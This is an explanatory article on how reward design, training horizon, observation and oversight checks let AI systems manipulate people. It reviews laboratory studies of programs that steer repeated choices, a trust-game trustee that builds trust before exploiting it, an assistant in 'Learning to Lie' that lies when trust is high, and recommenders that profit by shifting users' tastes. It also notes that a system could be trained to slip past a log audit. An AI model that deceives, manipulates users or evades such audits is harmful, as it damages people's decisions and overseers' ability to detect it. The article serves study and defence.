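# Design choices that decide how far AI systems can manipulate human decisions

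## Adversarial influence and the design choices that permit it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system influences a person when its output changes what that person believes, wants or does. Search engines do this by ranking results, shopping sites by choosing which products to show, and chatbots by answering questions. Most of this influence is ordinary, and people seek out much of it. Problems become likely when a system can observe a person, vary what the person sees and receive a reward for the result, because such a system can end up steering people against their own interests. Whether a system meets these conditions depends largely on how its developers train it, collect feedback on it and design its interface.

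A customer asks a bank's chat assistant where to keep £5,000 set aside for emergencies. The bank's savings account pays 3% and a rival's pays 4%. The assistant might give both rates, set out the fees, and argue that the bank's account still suits emergency money better because withdrawals arrive the same day. This is rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. The assistant might instead skip the comparison, dwell on how it feels to lose one's savings, and mention that careful people stay with the bank they know. This is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning.

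Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of a goal, as when the assistant tells the customer that the rival has no deposit insurance although it does. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat deception as a special case of manipulation and note that manipulation can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can recite real recent crashes. Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, though they may still reason well about the bad options they have. The bank would be coercing the customer if it froze their current account until they moved the £5,000 into its savings product.

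Nudging changes how options appear without removing any of them, for instance by listing the bank's account first. Whether nudges manipulate is still disputed. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon speaks of 90% survival than of 10% fatality. Because the surgeon has to put one figure first, defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the order deliberately is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) has a good reply, which is that everyone gets jostled on a packed train, but that does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival out of the door.

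Philosophers disagree about what unites the things people call manipulation. Some say that it bypasses reason, some that it tricks people into a faulty belief or emotion, and some that it applies pressure short of coercion. A theory that requires hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice as they happen. A theory that requires pressure leaves out lies, which can deceive people without pressuring them. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would condemn a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet. The phrase "bypasses or weakens" is a compromise that covers both guilt trips and tricks, though it leaves some borderline cases hard to judge.

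*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm, the damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the decision. On this account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, good arguments may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. Manipulation always does process harm, even when it leads a bank customer to choose the best account.

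Akbulut and colleagues turned the distinction into two measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The efficacy score also counts people whom the model persuaded with sound arguments, so a high score alone does not show manipulation. The distinction also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act defines the manipulation it bans mainly by its harmful outcomes.

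### Influence that nobody planned

Adversarial influence means steering a person's choices toward a target they have not agreed to, by exploiting how people learn and decide. The word "adversarial" comes from security research on machine learning, where an adversarial input is one crafted to make a model fail. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) applied the idea to people. They trained a program, called the adversary, to choose the feedback that volunteers received in simple decision tasks, so that the volunteers' choices moved toward a pattern fixed in advance. "Adversary" describes the program's role without implying a motive. The same method can serve cooperative ends, and one version pushed players of an exchange game toward a fair outcome.

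A company can produce adversarial influence without anyone there intending it. Suppose a bank's software tries twelve wordings of a reminder, counts the deposits that follow each one, and keeps the most successful. That message may work by making customers ashamed of their spending, even though nobody at the bank chose to shame them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this kind of algorithm, and philosophers have responded to it in several ways. One could hold that manipulation requires no state of mind, or that it does and the software therefore manipulates nobody. Others allow that technology manipulates in a looser sense. Another view is that the software manipulates because its designer took too little care over how it would affect people.

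The carelessness view is the most useful for design because designers can take more care. Research on interfaces often sets motive aside. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) call a design feature harmful if it leads users to act to their own detriment, whatever the designer intended, partly because outsiders can rarely establish that intent.

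### How training can favour influence

The reminder software keeps whatever scores best, and modern AI training does something similar on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for each, called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that score well. The developer writes down or measures a stand-in for what they want, such as a click or an approving rating, and training pushes the system toward whatever raises the reward.

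A chat model starts as a general language model that learns patterns from a huge body of text. Late in development, post-training turns it into a product with a particular behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models. It then has the model respond to prompts, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's final behaviour.

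Some of those signals come from paid annotators who compare answers, and others come from users, through thumbs-up clicks and similar feedback. Since people cannot rate every answer in a training run, developers often build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a score such as human approval. Developers then use its predictions to train the first model or to pick the best of several drafts. Each of these steps can favour influence over substance. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone may win raters' approval even when the answer is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

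After training, the company that deploys a chat model can steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually doesn't see. A bank could buy a general-purpose model and, without retraining it, tell it in one paragraph to favour the bank's products.

The horizon is how far into the future training counts rewards. To see why it matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's assistant earns one point in any month when the customer accepts a product it recommends. The customer accepts a candid assistant's recommendations 30% of the time. Another assistant spends the first month making the customer doubt their own judgement about money. The customer accepts its recommendations only 10% of the time that month, but 50% of the time in every month after.

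| Horizon | Candid assistant, expected points | Undermining assistant, expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 months | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Extending the period that training counts from one month to a year shifts the favoured behaviour from candour to undermining the customer. With rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, a system with horizon *H* maximises the expected sum *r*₁ + … + *r*ₕ, and its first action can raise the later terms by changing the customer's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about addiction, which a recommender cannot cause in a single step but might cause over many. A short horizon does not remove the problem entirely, because a sensational headline is rewarded immediately.

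### Four axes and a willing user

Carroll and colleagues set out four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when changing that person's beliefs, tastes or behaviour would raise its reward. One way to look for such an incentive is to draw a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to their effects and on to the reward. For example, if a path to the reward runs through a customer's fear of switching banks, the system has an incentive to affect that fear. Intent here means that the system's behaviour reflects some reasoning or planning about how an action will serve its objective. Using the term this way doesn't imply that the system is conscious or shift responsibility away from its designers. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change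 them. Influence is harmful if it leaves the person worse off, and judging this requires some view of what would have happened without it.

None of the four settles the matter alone. For example, a woman installs a fitness app, sets a goal of three runs a week, and asks it to push her. The app tries different messages and finds that guilt works best on her, with reminders that her running partner is waiting or that her streak will end at midnight. She runs three times a week, her health improves, and she is glad. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a similar case with a human coach, who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. They use it to show that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

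If the app earns reward for runs completed, it has an incentive to influence its user. So does a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it had no effect on them. An investigator can use such an incentive to decide where to look for manipulation, but it is weak evidence that manipulation is happening.

Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If guilt stopped working on the runner and the app switched to flattery, its messages would evidently depend on what they do to her. There is no agreed measure of intent, though. Dropping intent altogether also has a drawback, because a guilt message that the app sent once, at random, while trying things out would count the same as a settled policy of sending such messages.

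The app's influence is only partly covert. The runner knows that the app is pushing her, but she probably does not know that it tried other approaches first and settled on guilt because of how she responded. Carroll and colleagues classify an influence that a person is aware of as persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and as coercion if not. They do not specify how much the person must know to count as aware. Their scheme also does not obviously cover the open guilt trip, which most people would call manipulation although everyone involved can see it. Newer definitions disagree on whether manipulation must be covert. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in chat models, makes covertness part of the definition, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, treats it as common but not essential.

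The outcome was good for this runner but might not have been for another. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that an AI which persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. On process harm, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely parallel case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would say that Irving did right on balance, but that an honest method would have been better if one was available. The philosopher Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that even this kind of help fails to treat Tonya as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends.

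The same judgement applies to the app. It works towards the runner's own target, so its influence is not adversarial, but its method is partly manipulative and she agreed to it only in general terms. A designer could easily fix much of this by telling her which kinds of message the app uses and letting her turn off the ones meant to make her feel guilty.

If the running app were rewarded for minutes spent in the app instead of runs completed, its messages on the first day could be the same. A month later, when the runner has a sprained ankle and should rest, warning her about her streak could still increase the app's reward. The app would then be steering her toward spending more time in it, a target she never accepted.

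### Five questions about a design

The two versions of the app differ in a setting that the runner cannot see. Treating the person and the system as parts of one loop helps to find such settings. Ibrahim and colleagues take this idea from control engineering, where a thermostat reads the temperature of a room, turns the heating up or down, and reads the temperature again. In their model, the AI is the controller, and the interface presents the AI's output to the user and collects the user's response. A button that is hard to find therefore changes both what people do and what the system learns about them. The five questions that follow apply to a video feed or a companion app as well as to a bank.

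1. What can the system observe about the person? The savings assistant may see only the typed question, or it may also see the customer's balance, past hesitations and the hour of night. A closed-loop system adapts to each person's responses as they occur; an open-loop system follows a plan that ignores them. An open-loop plan can still steer people if it exploits something that most of them share.
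2. What can it vary? Choosing the order of three accounts gives a system far less room than writing free text, setting the tone and deciding when to send a message.
3. What earns it reward? Deposits, clicks, approving ratings and the customer's own later judgement of the advice would each train a different assistant.
4. Over what horizon? The answer is not always in the code. Carroll and colleagues note that a company which keeps retraining and adjusting a short-sighted system, and keeps the versions that make the most money, may be selecting for long-term influence anyway.
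5. What checks stand between the system and the person? OpenAI's list for ChatGPT in 2025 included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small share of users. A check that measures the same thing as the reward is a weak one, since it will approve whatever the reward has favoured.

### Ability without incentive, and the reverse

The first two questions mostly concern what a system is able to do to a person, and the next two concern whether it has an incentive to do it. A model trained on thousands of novels and sales scripts can write an excellent guilt trip, but if its reward depends only on accurate answers, training gives it no incentive to use that skill on a bank customer. A deployer can still supply a goal in the system prompt, as researchers do in experiments with goals hidden from the user, or a conversation may prompt the model to imitate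 the manipulation in its training text. Limits on what deployers may instruct and monitoring of what the model writes address these risks, which a better reward would do little to reduce.

A savings app might earn reward for every deposit but be able to send only one fixed monthly statement. Its reward would favour pressuring customers to deposit, but the app would have almost no way to do so. Carroll and colleagues list other reasons why a system may fail to act on an incentive, including limited data and too little training. They add that the incentive itself depends partly on ability, because trying to change people is rarely worthwhile for a system that can barely affect them. The app would therefore look harmless in testing. If the bank later gave it a chat window, a stronger model and a year of customer histories, the same reward would begin to favour effective pressure.

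A test of persuasive skill would flag the well-read model and pass the savings app, while a review of the reward would do the opposite. A developer needs to do both, and to repeat the review whenever the model or the interface changes, even if the reward does not.

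## Laboratory programs that learn to steer repeated choices

In a laboratory game, researchers can give a program both an incentive to steer people and the means to do it, then count how often it succeeds. Dezfouli and colleagues built three such games. In the simplest, a volunteer sees two squares side by side and picks one, 100 times. After each pick, the volunteer sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing, but never learns what the other square would have paid. Before each pick, the program, called the adversary, decides whether each square will pay. It earns a point whenever the volunteer picks the target square, which the researchers chose before the game. The researchers call the volunteer's winnings "learner rewards", but "payouts" is clearer because the adversary earns rewards too.

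### Training an adversary on a model of people

The adversary learns by trial and error, over as many as 900,000 training iterations. Practising on real people would take far too long, so the team first built a stand-in for them.

The stand-in is a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries along an internal state, in this case ten numbers that summarise the game so far. After each pick, the network takes in which square the person chose and whether it paid, updates the ten numbers, and outputs a probability for each square on the next pick. The team fitted it to the games of 484 earlier players, whose payouts no adversary had arranged. Fitting meant making this sum as small as possible over all players and picks:

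−Σ log π(*a*)

Here *a* is the choice a person made and π(*a*) is the probability the network had assigned to it beforehand. Picking a square adds 0.22 to the sum if the network had given that square a probability of 0.8, but 2.30 if it had given it 0.1, so confident mistakes add a lot to the sum.

The team then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. On each trial, the adversary receives the ten numbers, the network's current probabilities, the trial number and a count of the payouts it has already assigned to each square. It can then assign a payout to the left square, the right square, both or neither. Its reward is the total number of target picks over the whole game.

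Finally, the adversary played against new people. The network updated its ten numbers from each volunteer's real choices instead of making choices itself. The adversary used those numbers as a running summary of the person, which made it a closed-loop system.

Without limits, the adversary could easily succeed by always paying on the target square and never on the other. The researchers therefore required it to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square. The software enforced this rule by blocking a 26th payout on either square and forcing any leftover payouts into the last trials. Even though both squares were assigned the same number of payouts, the 157 volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, picked the target 70% of the time.

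### How to burn a payout

Every payout the adversary assigns counts toward the budget, whether or not the volunteer collects it. A payout on the right-hand square is wasted if the volunteer picks left on that trial, and Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left square is the target in a game of 100 choices. For half of the game, a volunteer favors left and picks it with probability 0.9. For the other half, the volunteer is undecided and picks it with probability 0.5. The volunteer will pick left about 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 = 70 times and right about 30 times. The adversary places all the payouts for both squares in the half where the volunteer favors left.

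| | Left (target) | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Expected picks | 70 | 30 |
| Payouts collected if spread evenly over the game | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Payouts collected if all fall in the left-leaning half | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Payouts per pick in that case | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The volunteer never sees 22.5 of the 25 payouts on the right. In their experience, the left square pays nearly four times as often, so choosing left seems sensible. The example holds the volunteer's habits fixed. In a real game, this lopsided experience would strengthen their tendency to choose left, making it even easier to use up the next right-hand payout without them seeing it.

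The adversary still has to get the player to favor the target square first. In simulated games, it often began with a run of payouts on the target, then made them less frequent once the player had settled there, which saved some for later. When the player switched to the other square, it briefly made target payouts more frequent. Some simulated players tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back. With these players, the adversary placed a payout on the other square immediately after each failed visit, just as the player was about to leave.

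An equal budget therefore guarantees much less than it seems to. A shop could promise as many discounts on a rival's product as on its own, then offer the rival's discounts only while the customer is asleep. A better rule would count the payouts people collect. Showing the volunteer what both squares had paid would also expose the burning. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), who introduced the two-square task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, mention this kind of full feedback as a possible variant. Testing it would be inexpensive and directly relevant to interface design.

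### Provoking errors and building trust

In the second game, volunteers saw 350 shapes one at a time. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back for a rare one, such as a blue triangle, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary could choose only the order of the shapes, not the payouts. It was also an open-loop system, with access only to the trial number and the count of each shape so far.

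The 139 volunteers who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the task, where people in the training data had made more errors. It did not put them all at the end, probably because people can handle a cluster by staying alert briefly. Two extra errors is a small effect, and some of it could reflect differences between the two groups, because the team did not assign volunteers to them at random. It collected the random-order games first, to train the network, and then ran the adversary on other people.

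The third game is about trust. In each of ten rounds, a volunteer playing the investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The adversary played the trustee, and the team trained two versions of it with different rewards.

The profit-seeking adversary's reward in each round was what it kept, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. Repaying nothing would always have maximized the current round's reward, but training counted all ten rounds, so the adversary learned to build trust before exploiting it. It repaid generously in the early rounds, returning up to 75% even to people who had invested very little. It then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing back in the last round. Against 209 volunteers, it earned significantly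 more than a trustee that repaid at random.

The fairness-seeking version received no reward until the last round, when its reward was the negative of the gap between the two players' total earnings. An investor who sends 10 units keeps 10, and the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns a third of that, both end the round with 20. An investor who sends only 4 keeps 16, while the trustee has at most 12, so no repayment can close the gap. Larger investments therefore helped this version too, and it also began by repaying cautious investors generously. With 155 volunteers, it left a smaller gap than either the profit-seeking or the random trustee.

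Someone watching a cautious investor's first few rounds would have struggled to tell which version of the adversary the investor was facing. The versions differed in their reward, which investors could not see. Other researchers have used the same method of imitating people, training a system against the imitation and testing it on new people, but with different goals. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the system earned reward for winning the votes of simulated players. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, rewarded theirs for the players' total return in a trust game with several participants. These are kinder targets than profit. Still, none of the investors had agreed to their adversary's target, even when that target was fairness. A reward based on votes does better in this respect because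 it gives players some say over where the system steers them.

### Observing the person and predicting them correctly

The closed-loop adversary had a large effect in the two-square game, and the open-loop adversary had a small effect in the shape game. The experiments cannot show how much of this difference came from observing the person, because the adversaries worked on different tasks, with different powers and different measures of success.

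Dan and Loewenstein's simulations come closer, because they keep the two-square task the same. Their simulated player was a Q-learner, a simple model that keeps a running estimate of how well each square pays and usually picks the better one. They tried three ways of assigning the 25 payouts per square:

- A common-sense schedule put all the target's payouts at the start and all the other square's at the end. The player picked the target 55% of the time.
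- A schedule that the researchers optimised against the Q-learner, but fixed in advance, reached 64%. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules to choose from.
- A neural network that set each payout according to the player's earlier picks reached 70%.

Modelling the player therefore added nine points, and observing the individual player added another six. These figures are for the most favourable case, in which the designer knows exactly how the player learns. When Dan and Loewenstein optimised for CATIE, a rival model of human choice, and tested the result on the same Q-learner, the fixed schedule dropped to 53% and the adaptive one to 52%, both worse than common sense.

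Dezfouli and colleagues found the same sensitivity. They trained one adversary on Q-learners and another on a network fitted to people. The adversary trained on Q-learners reached 73.4% against Q-learners but only 58.1% against the human-fitted network. The other reached only 55.2% against the model of Q-learners. Both cross-tests were simulations without human participants. But together with Dan and Loewenstein's results, they suggest that observing someone is of little use to a system whose model of how the person learns is wrong.

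Even the well-matched adversary did worse against real people, reaching 70% against the volunteers compared with 76.4% against its own model of them. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new volunteers may have differed from the people in the training data. They also describe a more general weakness of the method, known as covariate shift, in which the adversary pushes players into situations that rarely arise in ordinary games, so the model of the player has little data about those situations. One remedy is to collect data from the steered games, refit the model and retrain the adversary. A laboratory would have to pay for another round of volunteers to do this, whereas a company that logs every response to its product already has the data.

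A designer who wants to limit steering can therefore restrict access to the individual's history, which the part of the system that sets prices, prizes or discounts may not need. The designer can also restrict the use of pooled logs to build a predictive model of users. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, this second restriction would have limited steering more, although a common-sense schedule still had some effect without either kind of data.

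### Learned adversaries and a hand-written rule

Dan and Loewenstein published their simulations to launch the Choice Engineering Competition, which invited researchers to bias people's picks in the two-square task. Entrants could work as "choice engineers", using a quantitative model of learning, or as "choice architects", using psychological principles and intuition. The competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for programs that adapted to the player. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the engineering approach was the most successful.

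The highest score in the whole competition, however, went to a rule that its designers wrote by hand from a psychological hunch. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the rule, called RaCaS for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Of the competition's 3,521 participants, 262 faced RaCaS, and they picked the target 69.8% of the time. The engineers' victory most likely came in the fixed-schedule track, which the organisers had already covered in a 2023 preprint, and this would explain why the two accounts of who won seem to conflict.

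In *Behind RaCaS*, one of its designers recalls that the idea came from watching colleagues try out early schedules and hearing them repeatedly say they had figured out the logic. The team therefore built RaCaS around a pattern that players could find. In the first 11 trials, every second pick of the target is rewarded. Then every third pick is rewarded, then every fourth, and from trial 41 every fifth, after which the gaps shorten again. Picking the other square breaks the pattern, which resumes only when the player commits to the target again. Ten unrewarded picks in a row bring back an easier pattern.

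RaCaS also wastes the other square's payouts, by putting them on trials where the target also pays or leaving them until the end. Someone following the pattern is unlikely to switch squares just as the next cent is due. Its designers used intuition to arrive at the same trick that Dezfouli's adversary found by trial and error.

RaCaS players collected about three-quarters of their payouts from the target. They earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have made by picking at random. Those who divided their picks fairly evenly averaged 28 cents, and the rest averaged 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a liking for predictable outcomes from a feeling of control or a dislike of ambiguity.

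These results give no evidence that learning beats a good simple rule on this task. A learned adversary scored 70% and a hand-written rule scored 69.8%. Comparing them is reasonable because both studies used 100 picks, 25 payouts per square, a 40-cent fee, one cent per payout and volunteers from the same marketplace, and Dezfouli's team adapted the competition's software. But nobody randomly assigned people to the two programs, and the studies took place at different times. The effect size reported for RaCaS also implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If Dezfouli's volunteers varied as much, chance alone could shift the difference between the two averages by more than three points either way.

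Learning has a different advantage in that it needs data instead of insight. Dezfouli and colleagues used one method to arrange payouts, order shapes and set repayments in different games. The designers of RaCaS would have needed a new idea for each game.

The competition also provides the best human evidence on what a closed loop adds. The RaCaS team entered fixed schedules too, and the best of these reached about 64%, close to the winner of that track. The more successful of the two RaCaS versions beat the winning fixed schedule by 3 to 8 points. The organisers assigned people to schedules at random, so the comparison between programs is fair, and the result agrees well with the six-point difference in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observing people's choices, because RaCaS and the fixed schedules were also based on different ideas.

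*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a learned model with a psychological one. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant answered honestly, with 75% accuracy, for the first ten rounds. After that it could lie, and did so by backing the team's most accurate player when that player was wrong.

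Two versions of the assistant decided when to lie by forecasting how much the team would trust it. One used a neural network fitted to data, and the other used a formula from psychology that tallies successes and failures. The network version clearly lowered scores in its 13 teams. Scores also fell in the formula version's 12 teams, but that could have been chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the versions was statistically significant, but better forecasting may not fully explain it, because the versions also planned different distances ahead and maximised slightly different rewards. Musaffar and colleagues (2026) write in the version of their paper for the ICLR machine-learning conference that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind".

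### Auditing behavioural logs for steering

If steering changes how people respond to payouts, it may leave traces in their choices. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper, George, Iyer and colleagues look for such traces in the two-square and shape tasks. They replace the larger network with one whose internal state has only four numbers, so they can map how a player's preference moves after each outcome.

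The audit depends on a feature of this map called a fixed point, which is the level where a player's preference settles if they keep picking the same square and getting nothing. George and colleagues measured it on a log-odds scale, where zero means indifference, and found −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If positive values mean a preference for the square, the chance of picking it again settles at about 44% in ordinary play and about 75% under the adversary. Ordinary players drift away from a square that has stopped giving rewards, while steered players keep choosing it, as one would expect if they had learned that it gives rewards only occasionally.

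George and colleagues go further and conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decision-making instead of acting pick by pick. Their results also allow a more modest reading, because the network's map could change even if the person's way of learning stayed the same. In steered games, the payouts depend on what the player is about to do, so a network fitted to those games learns from an unusual set of examples. This may not matter much to an auditor, who can use the map as a warning sign either way, but it matters for claims about what happened in people's minds.

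The researchers propose using the method to audit services. An investigator would fit the small network to a service's behavioural logs, calculate the fixed point for each user, and flag users who had drifted outside the range found in natural behaviour. The researchers also report that a person's baseline predicts how susceptible they will be (r = −0.60), and that the 36% who resisted were nearly indifferent at baseline. If they measured susceptibility as movement away from the baseline, some of this correlation is a statistical artefact, because a baseline that is low by chance tends to be followed by a rise even without an adversary.

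George and colleagues call the audit deployable, which seems premature outside tasks like these two. An auditor would need logs that record each choice together with its reward. That is easy when the reward is a cent, but a video service does not know what a viewer got out of a clip. The auditor would also need enough data on each person. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), a study of networks of this kind, found that a few hundred trials per participant can be enough if the model also learns from other people's data. It tested the networks only on reward-learning tasks, which are much more orderly than everyday phone use.

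The reference range is even harder to obtain, because it has to come from people using the same service without steering, and a service that has always optimised its feed may have no such users. If the auditor flags everyone outside the central 95% of the range, a service with a million users and no steering will produce 50,000 false alarms. Comparing whole groups, such as users before and after a design change, would be more reliable than labelling individuals. A developer who knew about the audit could also train a system to keep users inside the normal range.

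An investigator also couldn't tell from drift what the steering was for. An app that teaches patience with a difficult exercise might move the same fixed point that a slot machine moves. The investigator could use the audit to decide where to look, but would still have to examine the system's reward.

### From cents to larger stakes

The volunteers had little reason to resist. A RaCaS player who split their picks evenly gained about three cents, and most people would put more thought into a larger decision, such as where to keep £5,000. The squares also meant nothing to the volunteers, who could not compare offers elsewhere or consult a friend.

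RaCaS shifted behaviour by 1.16 standard deviations, far more than nudges do in field research. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. Some of the difference must come from the closed loop, since RaCaS could respond after every pick and a typical nudge is a single fixed change. Much of the rest probably comes from the game being so bare that nothing competes with the program for the player's attention. The designers argue that 69.8% is a lower bound on what RaCaS could do, because they chose several of its settings arbitrarily. It is fair to expect a tuned version to do better in the same game, but their argument gives no reason to expect anything like 70% outside it.

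Feedback is another difference, because Musaffar's assistant needed to know after every round who had been right, and few real tasks supply this information. Musaffar and colleagues believe that their attack would be largely ineffective in practice for such reasons. But the students also relied on that feedback to detect the assistant's failures, and they trusted it less as these mounted, though only after it had done its damage. A hospital team that waits months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct would be harder to attack in this way and also slower to notice an attack.

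Large companies also have resources that these researchers lacked. Dezfouli's team worked from 484 people's games and had to practise on a simulation, while a platform with millions of users can experiment on the users themselves for years and keep what works. The experiments show that this kind of steering is possible with modest data and a strict budget, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a commercial product. None of the studies checked whether steering changes what people want, such as whether volunteers came to like the left-hand square, but a system that recommends videos every day for years could well change its users' tastes.

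## Recommenders that gain by changing their users' tastes

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually by predicting what they will click, watch or share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video service can show a user one of two items. Item A, a gardening video, gets 0.5 clicks on average now, and another gardening video will get 0.5 on the next visit. Item B, a clip of celebrities quarrelling, gets only 0.4 now, but it gives the user a taste for such clips, so another one will get 0.8 on the next visit.

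| | This visit | Next visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system trained on one visit picks A, and a system trained on two picks B. Many developers discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. B then has the higher total when 0.4 + 0.8γ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ, which happens when γ is above one third. The system can therefore gain by changing the user even when tomorrow's clicks count for less than half as much as today's.

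The user isn't necessarily worse off, since a music service that introduces someone to jazz could produce the same totals. But the two-visit system would pick B whether or not the user welcomed the change, because its reward depends only on clicks. A chat model trained on its users' thumbs-up ratings can have the same incentive.

Training on one visit at a time looks like an easy way out, but another stage of development may still reward the change.

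### How an outer loop restores a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the changes an algorithm's outputs cause in the data it later receives, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender can change who uses the service, for example by driving moderate readers away with inflammatory stories, or it can change what a given reader wants. Either change can help a system that is scored on how well it predicts clicks, since some people are easier to predict than others. Such shifts are sometimes welcome, as when a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts by changing how drivers behave.

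They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn the rewarded behaviour no matter how long it trained. One-visit training hides the incentive to show item B. But showing item B still brings extra clicks, so any process that selects systems by their later results can favour systems that show it.

Population-based training is one such process. Developers train many copies of a model side by side and regularly overwrite the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. An inner loop trains each copy and may use only the current reward, while an outer loop compares the copies' scores. If one copy happened to show item B earlier, its user now clicks more, so it scores well and the outer loop duplicates it, even if no copy plans ahead.

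Krueger and colleagues tested the idea in a small prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, much as showing item B brings fewer clicks now but more later.

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

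An agent trained only on the current round should always defect. Defecting is the desired behavior here, because cooperating represents changing the user. The agents almost always defected without an outer loop, but they often cooperated with population-based training, especially in large populations with frequent copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual cooperator, and frequent copying gives its behavior more chances to spread.

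Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared scores after every round, which is too soon for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because agents tend to repeat their moves, so one that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round and is collecting the bonus. To check, they removed the outer loop and trained a simple Q-learner on the current reward alone. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up mostly cooperating, because it credited cooperation with points that its previous move had earned. This happened only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to favour it, so the failure is possible but not typical.

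They also built a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a type of reader an article at the top of the page always increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Adding an outer loop of population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and moved readers' interests further. Better learning could explain some of this, so the researchers compared systems at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more shift than ordinary training, and at low accuracy with less shift. The experiment shows that an outer loop can speed up such a shift, but not that real readers respond this way, because the researchers wrote the rule that exposure increases interest.

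### Context swapping

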